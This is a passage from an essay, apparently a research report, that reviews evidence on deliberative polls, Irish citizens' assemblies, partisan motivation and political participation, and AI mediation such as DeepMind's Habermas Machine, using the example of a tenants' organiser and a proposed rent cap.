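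The weekend also reduced affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side rather than disagreement with their policies. Participants rated each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings did not change. The largest rise, from 5 to 29, was among Republicans who had taken extreme positions on at least 16 proposals, but there were only ten such Republicans. All these ratings were still well below 50, so participants on the whole still disliked the other party, but less than before. Mouffe could accept this result more easily than a consensus, because in her account adversaries don't have to like each other.

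Fishkin and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people who expect to justify their views to others have a motive to get things right, whereas people arguing for their own side mostly look for support. Second, contact between hostile groups tends to reduce prejudice when the groups meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have institutional backing, as the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. The Dallas groups met all four conditions. Every participant received the full treatment, so the experiment can't show which part of it mattered.

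People who volunteer to spend a weekend discussing tax policy with strangers may also be unrepresentative of the public. Before the event, however, participants and the control group had much the same opinion of people who strongly disagreed with them, and they did about equally well on five of seven questions of general political knowledge. These similarities reduce the concern about self-selection but don't eliminate it.

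### A year later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys of both groups in July 2020 and before and after that November's presidential election. The researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July the participants had gone much of the way back to their old views. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy opinions.

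Oddly, a weekend that had little lasting effect on participants' opinions had a large effect on their votes. In October 2020 the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, while the participants preferred him by 28.2. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more inclined to think their own opinions worth hearing. Ten months later, they had also become better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress, although the event in Dallas hadn't covered this. The researchers checked whether the gap arose because participants judged the government's handling of the pandemic more harshly, and found that they hadn't.

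The 28 points probably overstate what the weekend did. Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a model that predicts people's votes from what they said before the event. It was about right for most participants and underestimated support for Biden mainly among those with scores between 3 and 5, moderates leaning slightly left. Some of the gap between participants and the control group may therefore reflect who was in each group. The change in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by only about 2 percentage points overall and 6 among the moderates. Moderates who took part were 6.4 points more likely than those in the control group to say they would vote at all, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

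Fishkin and colleagues don't regard the fading of opinions as a failure. A mini-public is meant to tell a government what people think once they have weighed the arguments, and it can do that even if its members later forget the arguments. The fading matters more to anyone who hopes deliberation will make people better citizens permanently, which is closer to what a company would want if it trained its assistant to encourage deliberation. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu examines whether the effects last in a group with less settled habits, more than 400 young Americans who met in July 2024 and answered two surveys afterwards.

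### Two Irish assemblies

Irish governments have used citizens' assemblies to decide what to put to the voters, whereas America in One Room didn't advise anyone in particular. Ireland therefore offers a test of whether the wider electorate agrees with a mini-public's conclusions.

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution. It gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so banned abortion in almost all circumstances. Politicians were reluctant to reopen the question, and in 2016 they handed it to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. The members spent five weekends on abortion and heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides.

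In April 2017 the assembly's members voted by 79 to 12 against keeping the existing wording, according to Business Post's *Huge support for vote on Eighth Amendment*. They preferred replacing it with a clause that left the matter to parliament to simply repealing it. The next day 64 per cent voted for abortion to be legal whatever the woman's reasons, as McGrath and Baker (2017) reported in *Citizens’ Assembly Overwhelmingly Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access*. In the May 2018 referendum, about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. Turnout was 64 per cent, and every constituency except Donegal voted in favour, Palese (2018) notes in *The Irish abortion referendum*.

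The two percentages come from votes on different questions, so their similarity does not show that the assembly predicted the referendum result. The assembly voted on the reasons for which a woman could have an abortion, whereas the referendum was on letting parliament legislate, and the government had promised a law allowing abortion on request only in the first twelve weeks. De Londras (2018) observes in *The Irish Referendum on Abortion* that the assembly went further than most politicians would accept, and that politicians made the final proposals considerably more conservative.

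It is uncertain how much the assembly contributed to the result. In *The death of conservative Ireland?*, Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020) found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes, but people who follow politics closely enough to have heard of it might have voted Yes anyway. The same researchers say that age and long-standing social divisions were key to the outcome. De Londras also stresses the decades of activism that came before, and sees the assembly as mediating between what activists demanded and what cautious politicians would risk. An agonist can therefore argue that organised campaigners deserve a good share of the credit, because they had spent years making repeal a serious option before the assembly's 99 members discussed it.

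The losing side never accepted that the discussion was fair. The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a farce that had "abandoned even the pretence of balance", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. A losing side has an obvious motive to say this, but the complaint is still a problem for any mini-public that relies on balanced information, because the organisers can't decide for their opponents whether the information was balanced.

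A later assembly had much less success with voters. In 2021 the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality recommended replacing the constitution's passage about a woman's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to support care. It also recommended that the constitution protect families not based on marriage. The government put two amendments to voters on 8 March 2024, and most parties in parliament supported them. Nearly 68 per cent of voters rejected the amendment on the family and nearly 74 per cent rejected the one on care.

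The government had rewritten the proposals. The assembly wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's wording said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. Some carers and disabled people campaigned against the amendment because of this change. Other voters disliked the phrase "durable relationships", which nobody could define precisely. So the defeat doesn't show that the public rejected what the assembly had asked for. But politicians also altered the assembly's proposals on abortion, and those passed. A more important difference may be that the Irish had been arguing about abortion for 35 years, in homes and churches as well as in parliament, while many voters encountered the care amendment only a few weeks before the vote.

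### Why should everyone else go along?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University and herself a deliberative democrat, argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) that mini-publics should not have the power to make decisions, because other citizens would have to defer to them without a good reason to do so. Her objection fits the 2024 result well.

She considers two reasons someone might offer. One is that members of a mini-public have studied the issue and so judge it better than the rest of us. But if the quality of the decision is what matters, it would be a surprising coincidence if a random sample of citizens were always the best group to decide. Experts often know more, and organisers might get a more impartial group by excluding citizens with a stake in the matter, as courts do with juries. The argument also counts against elections, since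 most voters haven't studied the issues either.

The other reason is that members of a mini-public are like us, so they decide as we would have done. Lafont accepts that they are like us when they arrive, but the exercise is meant to change them, and the more it succeeds, the less they resemble the public they are supposed to represent. They also remain divided on questions that divide the public. Suppose a sample of the city's residents ends up 60 to 40 in favour of a rent cap. A landlord has no particular reason to believe he would have sided with the majority, since 40 percent of the people who studied the same material disagreed with it.

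Both arguments rest on the deliberative idea that people who have to obey a law are owed reasons for it. Reasons that convinced 500 people in a hotel haven't yet convinced anyone else. Lafont takes her example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who would have a commission that includes ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentences, to protect lenient ones from angry politicians. She replies that the public would remain as easy to inflame as before, and that democracies are "stuck with the people they have". Most Europeans regard the death penalty as a settled matter, and this protects them from a demagogue better than a commission could.

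One reply is that everybody relies on other people's judgement, and citizens stay independent if they choose whom to rely on and how far. Lafont has since distinguished political, reflective and informational blind deference in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020). Distinctions like these allow a citizen to accept facts from a mini-public without letting it make the decision. The reply works well when a mini-public only gives advice, but it is weaker when the mini-public's decision binds people who never chose to rely on it.

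Lafont accepts mini-publics as a way for a minority to challenge a majority. If a representative sample adopts the minority's view after hearing the case, she thinks everyone else has a reason to reconsider it. That is roughly what happened in Ireland before 2018. The assembly put a position to the country, campaigners on both sides fought over it, and the voters decided. On her view, the 2024 votes were democratic too, because the amendments needed the voters' endorsement and didn't get it.

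### When everyone in the room agrees

Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which people would discuss the issues in small groups before a presidential election. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) describe an experiment that suggests how such a holiday could go wrong. The 63 participants came from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each group contained people from only one city. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on an answer to each question.

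The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. After discussion, members of each group also held more similar views, and the two cities were further apart than before.

Cass Sunstein, one of the experimenters, has two explanations for this kind of result. The first is that like-minded people start with arguments that mostly favor one side. If six tenants each know a different story about a bad landlord, all six will know every story by the end of the evening. The second is that people compare themselves with the others in the room, and some adjust their opinions to stay in good standing. Neither process requires anyone to be rude or irrational, and the tenants could satisfy most of Habermas's conditions while both were happening.

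Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues replied by looking for such distortions in 21 deliberative polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. With 372 small groups and 139 issues, they had 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. They placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three things:

- **Polarisation:** the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has polarised by 0.1, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 has moderated by the same amount.
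- **Homogenisation:** members' opinions become more alike, so that their standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls.
- **Domination:** the group's average moves towards the view that its men, or its richer or better educated members, held at the start.

Groups polarised in 45 per cent of cases, and on average they moved very slightly towards the middle. Opinions became more alike in 60 per cent of cases, but the average fall in standard deviation was only 0.013, on a measure that can reach 0.5. Groups moved towards the more advantaged members' starting view slightly less than half the time, although this doesn't measure who did most of the talking. Although these average changes were small, the typical individual opinion moved by about a fifth of the scale.

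Luskin and colleagues infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments, since social pressure should have pushed groups in predictable directions. Their figures rule out a consistent bias like the one in the Colorado study. The figures are weaker evidence that people reasoned well, because opinions that drifted at random would also polarise about half the time. The reply also doesn't refute the Colorado result, because the study designs differed. Schkade and colleagues sorted people by outlook and asked them to try to agree on a group answer, while deliberative polls mix people and don't ask for a group answer.

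Like-minded groups don't always become more extreme either. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had like-minded and mixed groups play a dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept the result. They found that deliberation moderated people's preferences instead of polarising them. Dividing money in a laboratory doesn't involve party loyalty or news habits, so the experiment may lack part of what polarised the Colorado groups. But it does show that initial agreement isn't enough to make people more extreme.

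### What a chat can supply

Researchers have seldom varied the features of a deliberative poll one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The table compares the main features with what an assistant can offer a single user.

| Condition in a deliberative poll | In a one-to-one chat |
|---|---|
| Groups that mix people with opposed views | Missing. The assistant can describe an opponent or play one, but the user doesn't meet anybody. |
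| Briefings that people on opposed sides have checked | Possible for a few major issues. The assistant composes most answers on the spot, and no opponent sees them first. |
| A moderator who brings out neglected arguments | Available, but the same assistant is also the booklet and the panel of experts. |
| Hours of discussion | Available if the user wants it. |
| No group verdict, and a private final answer | Available. There is no group to please. |

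The first row matters most. When the organiser asks for an explanation of the rent dispute, the assistant serves the same purpose as a briefing booklet, and booklets alone seem to have little effect on opinions. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment inside a deliberative poll about airport expansion and revenue sharing around New Haven, Connecticut. Fishkin and colleagues' paper on Dallas cites it, with one other study, as evidence that people who only receive information hardly change their opinions. A chat might have a larger effect than a booklet because the organiser can object and get an answer, but results from deliberative polls can't establish that.

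Warmer feelings are even less likely to carry over. The organiser can ask the assistant to argue as a landlord would, and it may do so more fluently than the secretary. But if she is impressed, she has learned something about the assistant, not about landlords. In Dallas, a Democrat who found a Republican reasonable had met an actual Republican, had worked with him on a question for the experts, and would share three more meals with him. Software can help arrange such meetings. Stanford's online platform, which uses an automated moderator, has handled 104 small groups at once, but its participants still talk to one another.

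A chat could do more about the lopsided pool of arguments. An assistant can present the landlords' case better than most tenants can, and the organiser can hear it without losing face in front of her members. But a chat could also make things worse if she asks only for arguments on her own side and the assistant adds praise, because the conversation would then resemble the Boulder discussions on a smaller scale. Both companies' default rules on balance guard against this when she asks a question, but not when she asks for one-sided material, which she may well want often.

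Time constrains the assistant less than it constrains the organiser. The Dallas participants had about three hours on each subject, including small groups and plenary sessions, and had agreed in advance to spend that time listening to the other side. The organiser is trying to finish a speech and has made no such agreement. If an assistant acted as her moderator anyway, it would be copying the technique of a deliberative poll without the participant's consent. It could instead offer her the landlords' best arguments and let her decline.

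Vetting is the condition companies could most easily improve. They could ask opposed groups to check an assistant's standard account of rent control or abortion before users see it, as an advisory committee does with a booklet. At present they mostly compare finished answers, usually with another model as the grader. The Pro Life Campaign's complaint suggests that even careful vetting won't satisfy everyone, but a landlords' association would find it harder to call an account of rent control a farce if it had corrected that account itself.

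Lafont's objection also applies to an assistant. Suppose the city runs a deliberative poll, 60 per cent of the sample ends up supporting the cap, and the secretary asks what he should make of it. The assistant can tell him the result, which arguments moved people and why the other 40 per cent still disagreed. He may change his mind if someone gives him a reason, but the assistant shouldn't tell him that he would support the cap if he thought about it properly.

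## What does partisan contest do that deliberation does not?

The people who went to Dallas had agreed beforehand to give up a long weekend for politics. Anyone may attend a council hearing, but nobody has committed to, so someone has to persuade people to come. Agonists and defenders of partisanship think that taking a side motivates people to attend more than weighing both sides does. Research partly supports them, but it also shows that partisan feeling has drawbacks and that the most famous finding in their favour is less certain than it once looked.

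### Mixed company

The political scientist Diana Mutz made that finding well known in her book *Hearing the Other Side* (2006). In the autumn of 1996, interviewers asked a national sample of Americans to name up to three people with whom they talked about politics. They asked five questions about each person, including which presidential candidate that person favoured and how often the two disagreed. The 780 respondents described more than 1,700 discussion partners. Mutz combined the answers into a measure of cross-cutting exposure, the amount of political disagreement people encountered in their conversations.

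People with more exposure to opposing political views could give more good reasons for those views. They were also more tolerant, meaning more willing to uphold the civil liberties of political groups they disliked. But they took less part in politics. *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (Mutz, 2002) reports that they were less likely to intend to vote in 1996. In a second survey, from 1992, they were less likely to have voted and did fewer things like giving money, putting up signs and trying to persuade others. They also chose a candidate later, which left less time to campaign for one. All this held among people with similar political interest and equally strong party ties.

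Researchers in the 1940s had suspected this, but later studies failed to confirm it and most scholars dropped the idea. Those studies had usually inferred conflict from group membership, assuming, for example, that a Catholic businessman heard from Democrats at church and Republicans at work. Mutz instead asked people about their actual conversations.

Mutz considered two reasons why disagreement might discourage people from taking part in politics: hearing both sides could leave them ambivalent, or they could fear that taking a side would upset people they have to get along with. She measured ambivalence by how people rated the candidates. Someone who gives both candidates 90 out of 100 is torn, while someone who gives both 50 may not care. In most cases, controlling for ambivalence weakened the link between disagreement and inactivity only a little. The link was much stronger among people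 who said they avoided political talk because they disliked arguments or worried about making enemies. Controlling for both factors almost eliminated the link between disagreement and intending to vote. Even ambivalence appeared mainly in people who disliked conflict, and Mutz found no sign that opposing arguments alone produced it. A tenant may therefore be able to read the landlords' case without being discouraged from taking part, but still stay away because her brother-in-law is a landlord.

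These surveys can't prove that disagreement causes inactivity. Mutz points out that working on a campaign may surround a person with allies but voting doesn't, so inactivity is unlikely to explain exposure to disagreement in every case. Temperament might still explain both, since easy-going people may keep friends in every party and care less who wins.

### Does the trade-off hold up?

Mutz (2025) repeated the survey before the 2020 election, with the same questions in the same order, and reports the results in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*. Americans talked politics with an average of 2.01 people, up from 1.66 in 1996, and the share who could name nobody fell from 24 to 13 per cent. Almost all the new partners were like-minded, and the number of opponents hardly changed. Over the same period tolerance fell by about 9 per cent, turnout rose from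 52 to 66 per cent, and the gap between the number of reasons people could give for their own side and for the other more than doubled. Her theory predicts each of these changes, but 1996 and 2020 differed in so many ways that the match is only modest support for it.

Mutz's more important result came from counting allies and opponents separately, which she hadn't done before. People with more like-minded discussion partners were more likely to vote and campaign, but were less tolerant. The number of opponents they talked to made no significant difference to whether they voted. Mutz concedes that her earlier emphasis on opposing views "appears to have been misplaced". She still finds a tension between tolerance and participation, but it now seems to come from talking with allies. She ran no new experiments, however, and intolerant people may prefer friends who agree with them.

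Other researchers have mostly not found that disagreement demobilises people. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) pooled 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The average correlation was 0.002, effectively zero, and the result did not differ between surveys and experiments. *Listening Across Divides* (Mazorra-Correa and Monard, 2025) similarly found that talking with like-minded people was associated with more participation. Talking with people of other views had no significant effect overall, though it was associated with more participation among those who found it easier to listen to such views. *Democratic consequences of incidental exposure to political information* (Nanz and Matthes) found that even coming across political information while doing something else was associated with slightly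 more participation, although the link is much weaker when researchers follow the same people over time.

The best evidence on the other side is a field experiment conducted before North Carolina voted on a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage. A random sample of Democrats and Republicans received postcards summarising either liberal or conservative opinions on the amendment. *Cross-cutting Messages and Voter Turnout* (Shi, 2015) found that a card from the opposing side lowered turnout by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Most of the effect came from Republicans who received a Democratic message, and it was strongest among moderate supporters of traditional marriage.

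These results can be reconciled because a drop of 1.6 points is equivalent to a correlation of roughly −0.02, which falls within Matthes and colleagues' margin of error of −0.04 to 0.05. Their average therefore rules out a large general effect but not one the size of Shi's, which could still decide a close vote. Mutz's original finding is no longer settled, although the association between like-minded company and participation has held up.

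### Anger and the word "we"

Allies may matter partly because they give people a side to belong to. Political scientists disagree about why people volunteer for a party. Some favor an instrumental account, in which volunteers want the policies the party promises, while others favor an expressive account, in which the party is part of who volunteers are and they want their group to win.

In *Expressive Partisanship*, Huddy, Mason and Aarøe (2015) used four studies to compare partisan identity and issue positions as explanations of campaign activity and emotion. They measured partisan identity with several questions, including how important being a Democrat or Republican was to respondents and how often they said "we" rather than "they" when talking about the party. Partisan identity accounted for campaign activity better than strong views on the issues respondents cared about. In experiments,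 some participants read that their party was likely to lose and others that it was likely to win. Strong identifiers became angrier than weak ones at the threat of defeat and more enthusiastic at the promise of victory. People with strong, consistent positions on issues reacted no more emotionally than anyone else.

The experimenters could randomly assign the threat but not how strongly people identified with a party, so strong identifiers may differ from weak ones in other ways that make them quick to anger. *Expressive versus instrumental partisanship in multiparty European systems* (Huddy, Bankert and Davies, 2018) found that partisans in four European democracies reacted in much the same way as Americans, although levels of party identification varied by country.

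This fits Mouffe's view that politics needs collective passions as well as arguments. The organiser's "we" and "they" also seem sensible. "If they win on Thursday, they'll think they can do anything to us" threatens the group, while "A cap would reduce displacement" states a policy benefit. *Expressive Partisanship* suggests that the threat will anger more of her committed members. Tenants are not a party, so this is an extrapolation, but not a far-fetched one.

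The same findings are awkward for philosophers who defend partisanship by its principles. If identity motivates canvassers more than issues do, many of them may be closer to Muirhead's low partisans, who care about winning, than to his high ones. Anger would make them just as likely to attend the hearing if the cap were a bad idea.

### Who gets to speak?

Sanders and Young argue that deliberation favours people who already have status. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker tested a version of this charge by recording how long men and women spoke. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, each with between zero and five women. Each group had to agree on a fair way to share out money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The choices ranged from letting everyone keep their own earnings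 to dividing the total equally. A roll of the dice determined whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. The discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, without a moderator.

In a group of five, an equal share of the talking is 20 per cent. The table gives the average share per woman and per man in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
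|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Women spoke less than men in seven of the eight kinds of group, and in five of them the gap was statistically significant. When members privately named the most influential person in the group, those who had talked more received more votes, and nearly 70 per cent of the women received none. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, add that under majority rule, women in groups with few women received more hostile than friendly interruptions, and that both they and others then saw them as less influential.

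The critics have a point, but the size of the problem depends on how the group makes decisions. A lone woman did much better when the group needed her consent. Under majority rule, women caught up with men when the group included four women. Neither remedy works everywhere, since requiring unanimity also made a lone man talk more, raising his share of the conversation to 29 per cent.

Karpowitz and colleagues limited their experiment to white participants, so that race would not complicate the results, and ran it at only two sites. They also used one-tailed statistical tests, which make it easier to find a gap in the direction researchers expect. SSRC's *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, by members of the team, says that other social inequalities need the same kind of study. Deliberative polls use trained moderators, so speaking time may be more equal there.

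*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) reports that paying people to comment narrowed the gaps between those who posted a lot and those who posted little, while promoting a norm of civility had no detectable effect. An assistant that encourages civility may therefore not bring in the people who usually keep quiet.

None of this shows that contest is fairer. A lone woman in a group fared worst under majority rule, which is closer than unanimity to the contest agonists favour. There is more support for another partisan practice, in which each side meets separately before the sides meet together. Women talked for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority. Tenants who have never spoken in public might also find it easier to speak among other tenants first, and then be readier to speak in a meeting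 with landlords.

### What contest costs

Americans dislike their political opponents much more than they used to. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, partisans' average rating of the other party on the feeling thermometer fell from just under 50 degrees in the late 1970s to about 20 in 2020. Participants in America in One Room began with roughly the same rating. Mutz accepts that anger and enmity help to get people involved, but thinks they also make society less tolerant. She would like shorter campaigns and less politics in daily life.

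Dislike may do less damage than this suggests. In "Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not", Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) used experiments to change how people felt about the other party, and found no sign that these changes affected people's support for democratic norms. Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies similarly assumes that people can detest an opponent and still defend their right to compete. The fall in tolerance that Mutz measured is more serious than dislike because it concerns that right directly. She blames much of the weakening of democratic norms on political leaders who stopped upholding them, rather than on citizens who talk too little with the other side.

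A well-known Twitter experiment seems to show that hearing from opponents can itself increase polarization. In "Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization" (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues surveyed about 1,650 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and offered a randomly chosen group of them money to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, media outlets and campaign groups on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations, depending on how closely they paid attention. Democrats who followed the conservative account moved slightly to the left, but that could have been due to chance.

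The experiment counts more heavily against careless exposure to opposing views than against contest itself. Its participants had no common decision to make, and nobody on the other side knew they were there or would answer them. They received a stream of messages that politicians and activists had mostly written for their own supporters. Mouffe's adversaries, by contrast, face one another under shared rules. The Dallas participants also heard plenty of opposing views, yet they came to like the other party more. Agonists still can't dismiss the experiment entirely, because much real partisan contest now reaches people as a stream of such messages.

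Backlash also looks like the exception. In "Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization" (2021), Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people slightly less hostile to the opposing party and didn't measurably change their opinions. In "Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing" (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut what some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 election, and affective polarisation didn't measurably change. Neither experiment exactly reproduces the Twitter design, but together they make it hard to argue that opposing views generally drive people apart.

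### Could a balanced assistant keep people at home?

If tolerance and participation do trade off, an assistant that always adds the other side may inform its users but also make them less likely to take part in politics. This is an inference from studies of people, none of which involved an AI assistant. Researchers could test it directly by randomly giving users one-sided or two-sided answers before a real vote, then checking public records to see who voted.

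Mutz's explanation gives some reason to doubt that the effect would carry over to AI assistants. The people in her surveys who withdrew from politics seem mostly to have been protecting their relationships, and users have no social relationship with an assistant to protect. But Shi's postcards give some reason to worry that the effect would carry over, because their readers had no relationship with the sender either and some of them still didn't vote.

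The effect would probably be small for any one user. If the landlords' case kept people away from the hearing at the rate Shi found, an association that could otherwise bring one person from each of its four hundred households would lose about six. The organiser would still go, and the people lost would more likely be moderate supporters who ask the assistant whether the meeting is worth attending. Across all the users of a popular assistant, though, a drop in turnout of a percentage point or so would be a great many people.

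Even if the assistant treated both sides alike, tenants might lose more than landlords. They rely more on supporters filling the council chamber, because a landlord with a lawyer and direct access to a councillor can exert influence even if his supporters stay at home.

Mutz's 2020 results also suggest that the risk depends on where the assistant includes the opposing case. When the organiser asks for an explanation of the rent dispute, including the landlords' case is a little like adding one opponent to the people she talks with, and the number of opponents made no significant difference to voting. Her speech on Wednesday is for like-minded people, whose company does seem to be associated with voting. If the assistant adds the landlords' case to that speech, or removes its anger without telling her, it interferes with the kind of political contact that these studies most associate with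 participation.

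## What happens when AI mediates or argues in political discussion?

The organiser doesn't want the landlords' case in her rally speech, but she needs it for two of her other requests. Her joint statement has to contain wording the landlords would sign, and her rehearsal needs an opponent who argues as hard as they would. Researchers have tested AI systems as both mediators and advocates. In AI mediation, an AI system summarises, rephrases or reconciles what people in a political discussion say. This can bring small groups somewhat closer together, though critics doubt that it counts as deliberation. As an advocate, AI can change people's views on policy about as effectively as human writers can, which makes it a good but slightly risky opponent to rehearse against.

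### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", which hears from each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to one another.

Suppose five residents of the organiser's city use it to discuss whether the council should cap rent rises:

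1. Each resident privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, a reason for it.
2. A language model takes the five paragraphs and drafts sixteen statements that might speak for the whole group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the sixteen drafts, based on what that resident wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has a few winners to show.
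5. The residents rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each resident privately criticises the favourite. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the residents rank those too.
7. The residents choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The whole process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, tends to favour compromises. Suppose there are only three drafts: A calls for a strict cap, B for a cap that lets landlords recover repair costs, and C for no cap.

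| Predicted ranking | Two tenants | Two landlords | One undecided resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B |
| Second | B | B | C |
| Third | C | A | A |

The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs. Three of the five residents prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie and B would come last. When no draft beats all the others, the method compares the strength of chains of pairwise wins. It also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model can easily produce them.

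Both models learned from nearly 2,500 earlier participants. The drafting model imitates statements that earlier groups rated highly, and the predicting model learned from how participants ranked statements. Neither model checks facts, so if the residents all believe something false about rents, the group statement may well repeat it, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge.

### Did the groups agree more?

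To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues put 439 British participants into 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups still preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. People tend to prefer longer statements, and the machine's were longer, but participants agreed with them more even after the researchers controlled for length.

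Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, and a losing side would probably care about those qualities most. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional.

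The larger experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

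Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Reading a shared statement therefore seems to increase agreement more than reading separate opinions does. But these people couldn't reply to one another either, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. The effect also doesn't seem unique to AI, since members' views converged in a similar way when their group preferred the human mediator's statement.

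Minority opinions gained weight in the wording of the statements, but the minority gained supporters less often than the majority. Tessler and colleagues converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning and placed it on a line between a plain yes and a plain no. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statement. This rose to about 36 per cent after the round of criticism. The majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The weights show only which way a statement leans, so a statement could move towards one side without including that side's reasons.

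Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert witnesses that an ordinary assembly hears from. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Support for encouraging national pride also rose. Views on Brexit did not change.

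One worry is that the model might have a slant and pull people toward it. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the lean of a group's statements and the direction in which its members moved, and took this as evidence against the worry. But with only about 125 cases, they could have missed a modest link.

### An agreement nobody discussed

Habermas might not have recognised this process as deliberation, because he thought people reach an understanding by challenging one another's claims and giving reasons. Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that participants only write and rank, alone and in private, so nobody has to answer another person's objection. Anyone who changes their opinion does so in response to a text that a model predicted the group would accept.

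Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Habermas on consensus. Habermas asks people to argue with an openness to agreement, but he doesn't say they should end up agreeing, and he calls consensus "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar objection to Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. But the paper credits the machine with including dissenting voices.

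Some of Palomo Hernández's criticisms go too far. He describes the machine as adding up preferences in a utilitarian way, which fits a 2022 predecessor that maximised average predicted agreement better than it fits the 2024 system, which used a ranked vote. He also says the design makes it impossible to end without an explicit agreement. But a group statement can report a disagreement, such as "We all want faster repairs, and we disagree about the cap", and still win the vote. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse such a statement because it describes their differences fairly.

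A vaguer statement could also win endorsement. The organiser and the landlords' secretary would probably both endorse "Everyone deserves a safe home and a fair deal", which would commit neither of them to repairing a boiler. Aiming for endorsement does not in itself favour the useful statement over the empty one. The critique round helps only if somebody objects that the statement is empty.

### Polis and the developers of Bowling Green

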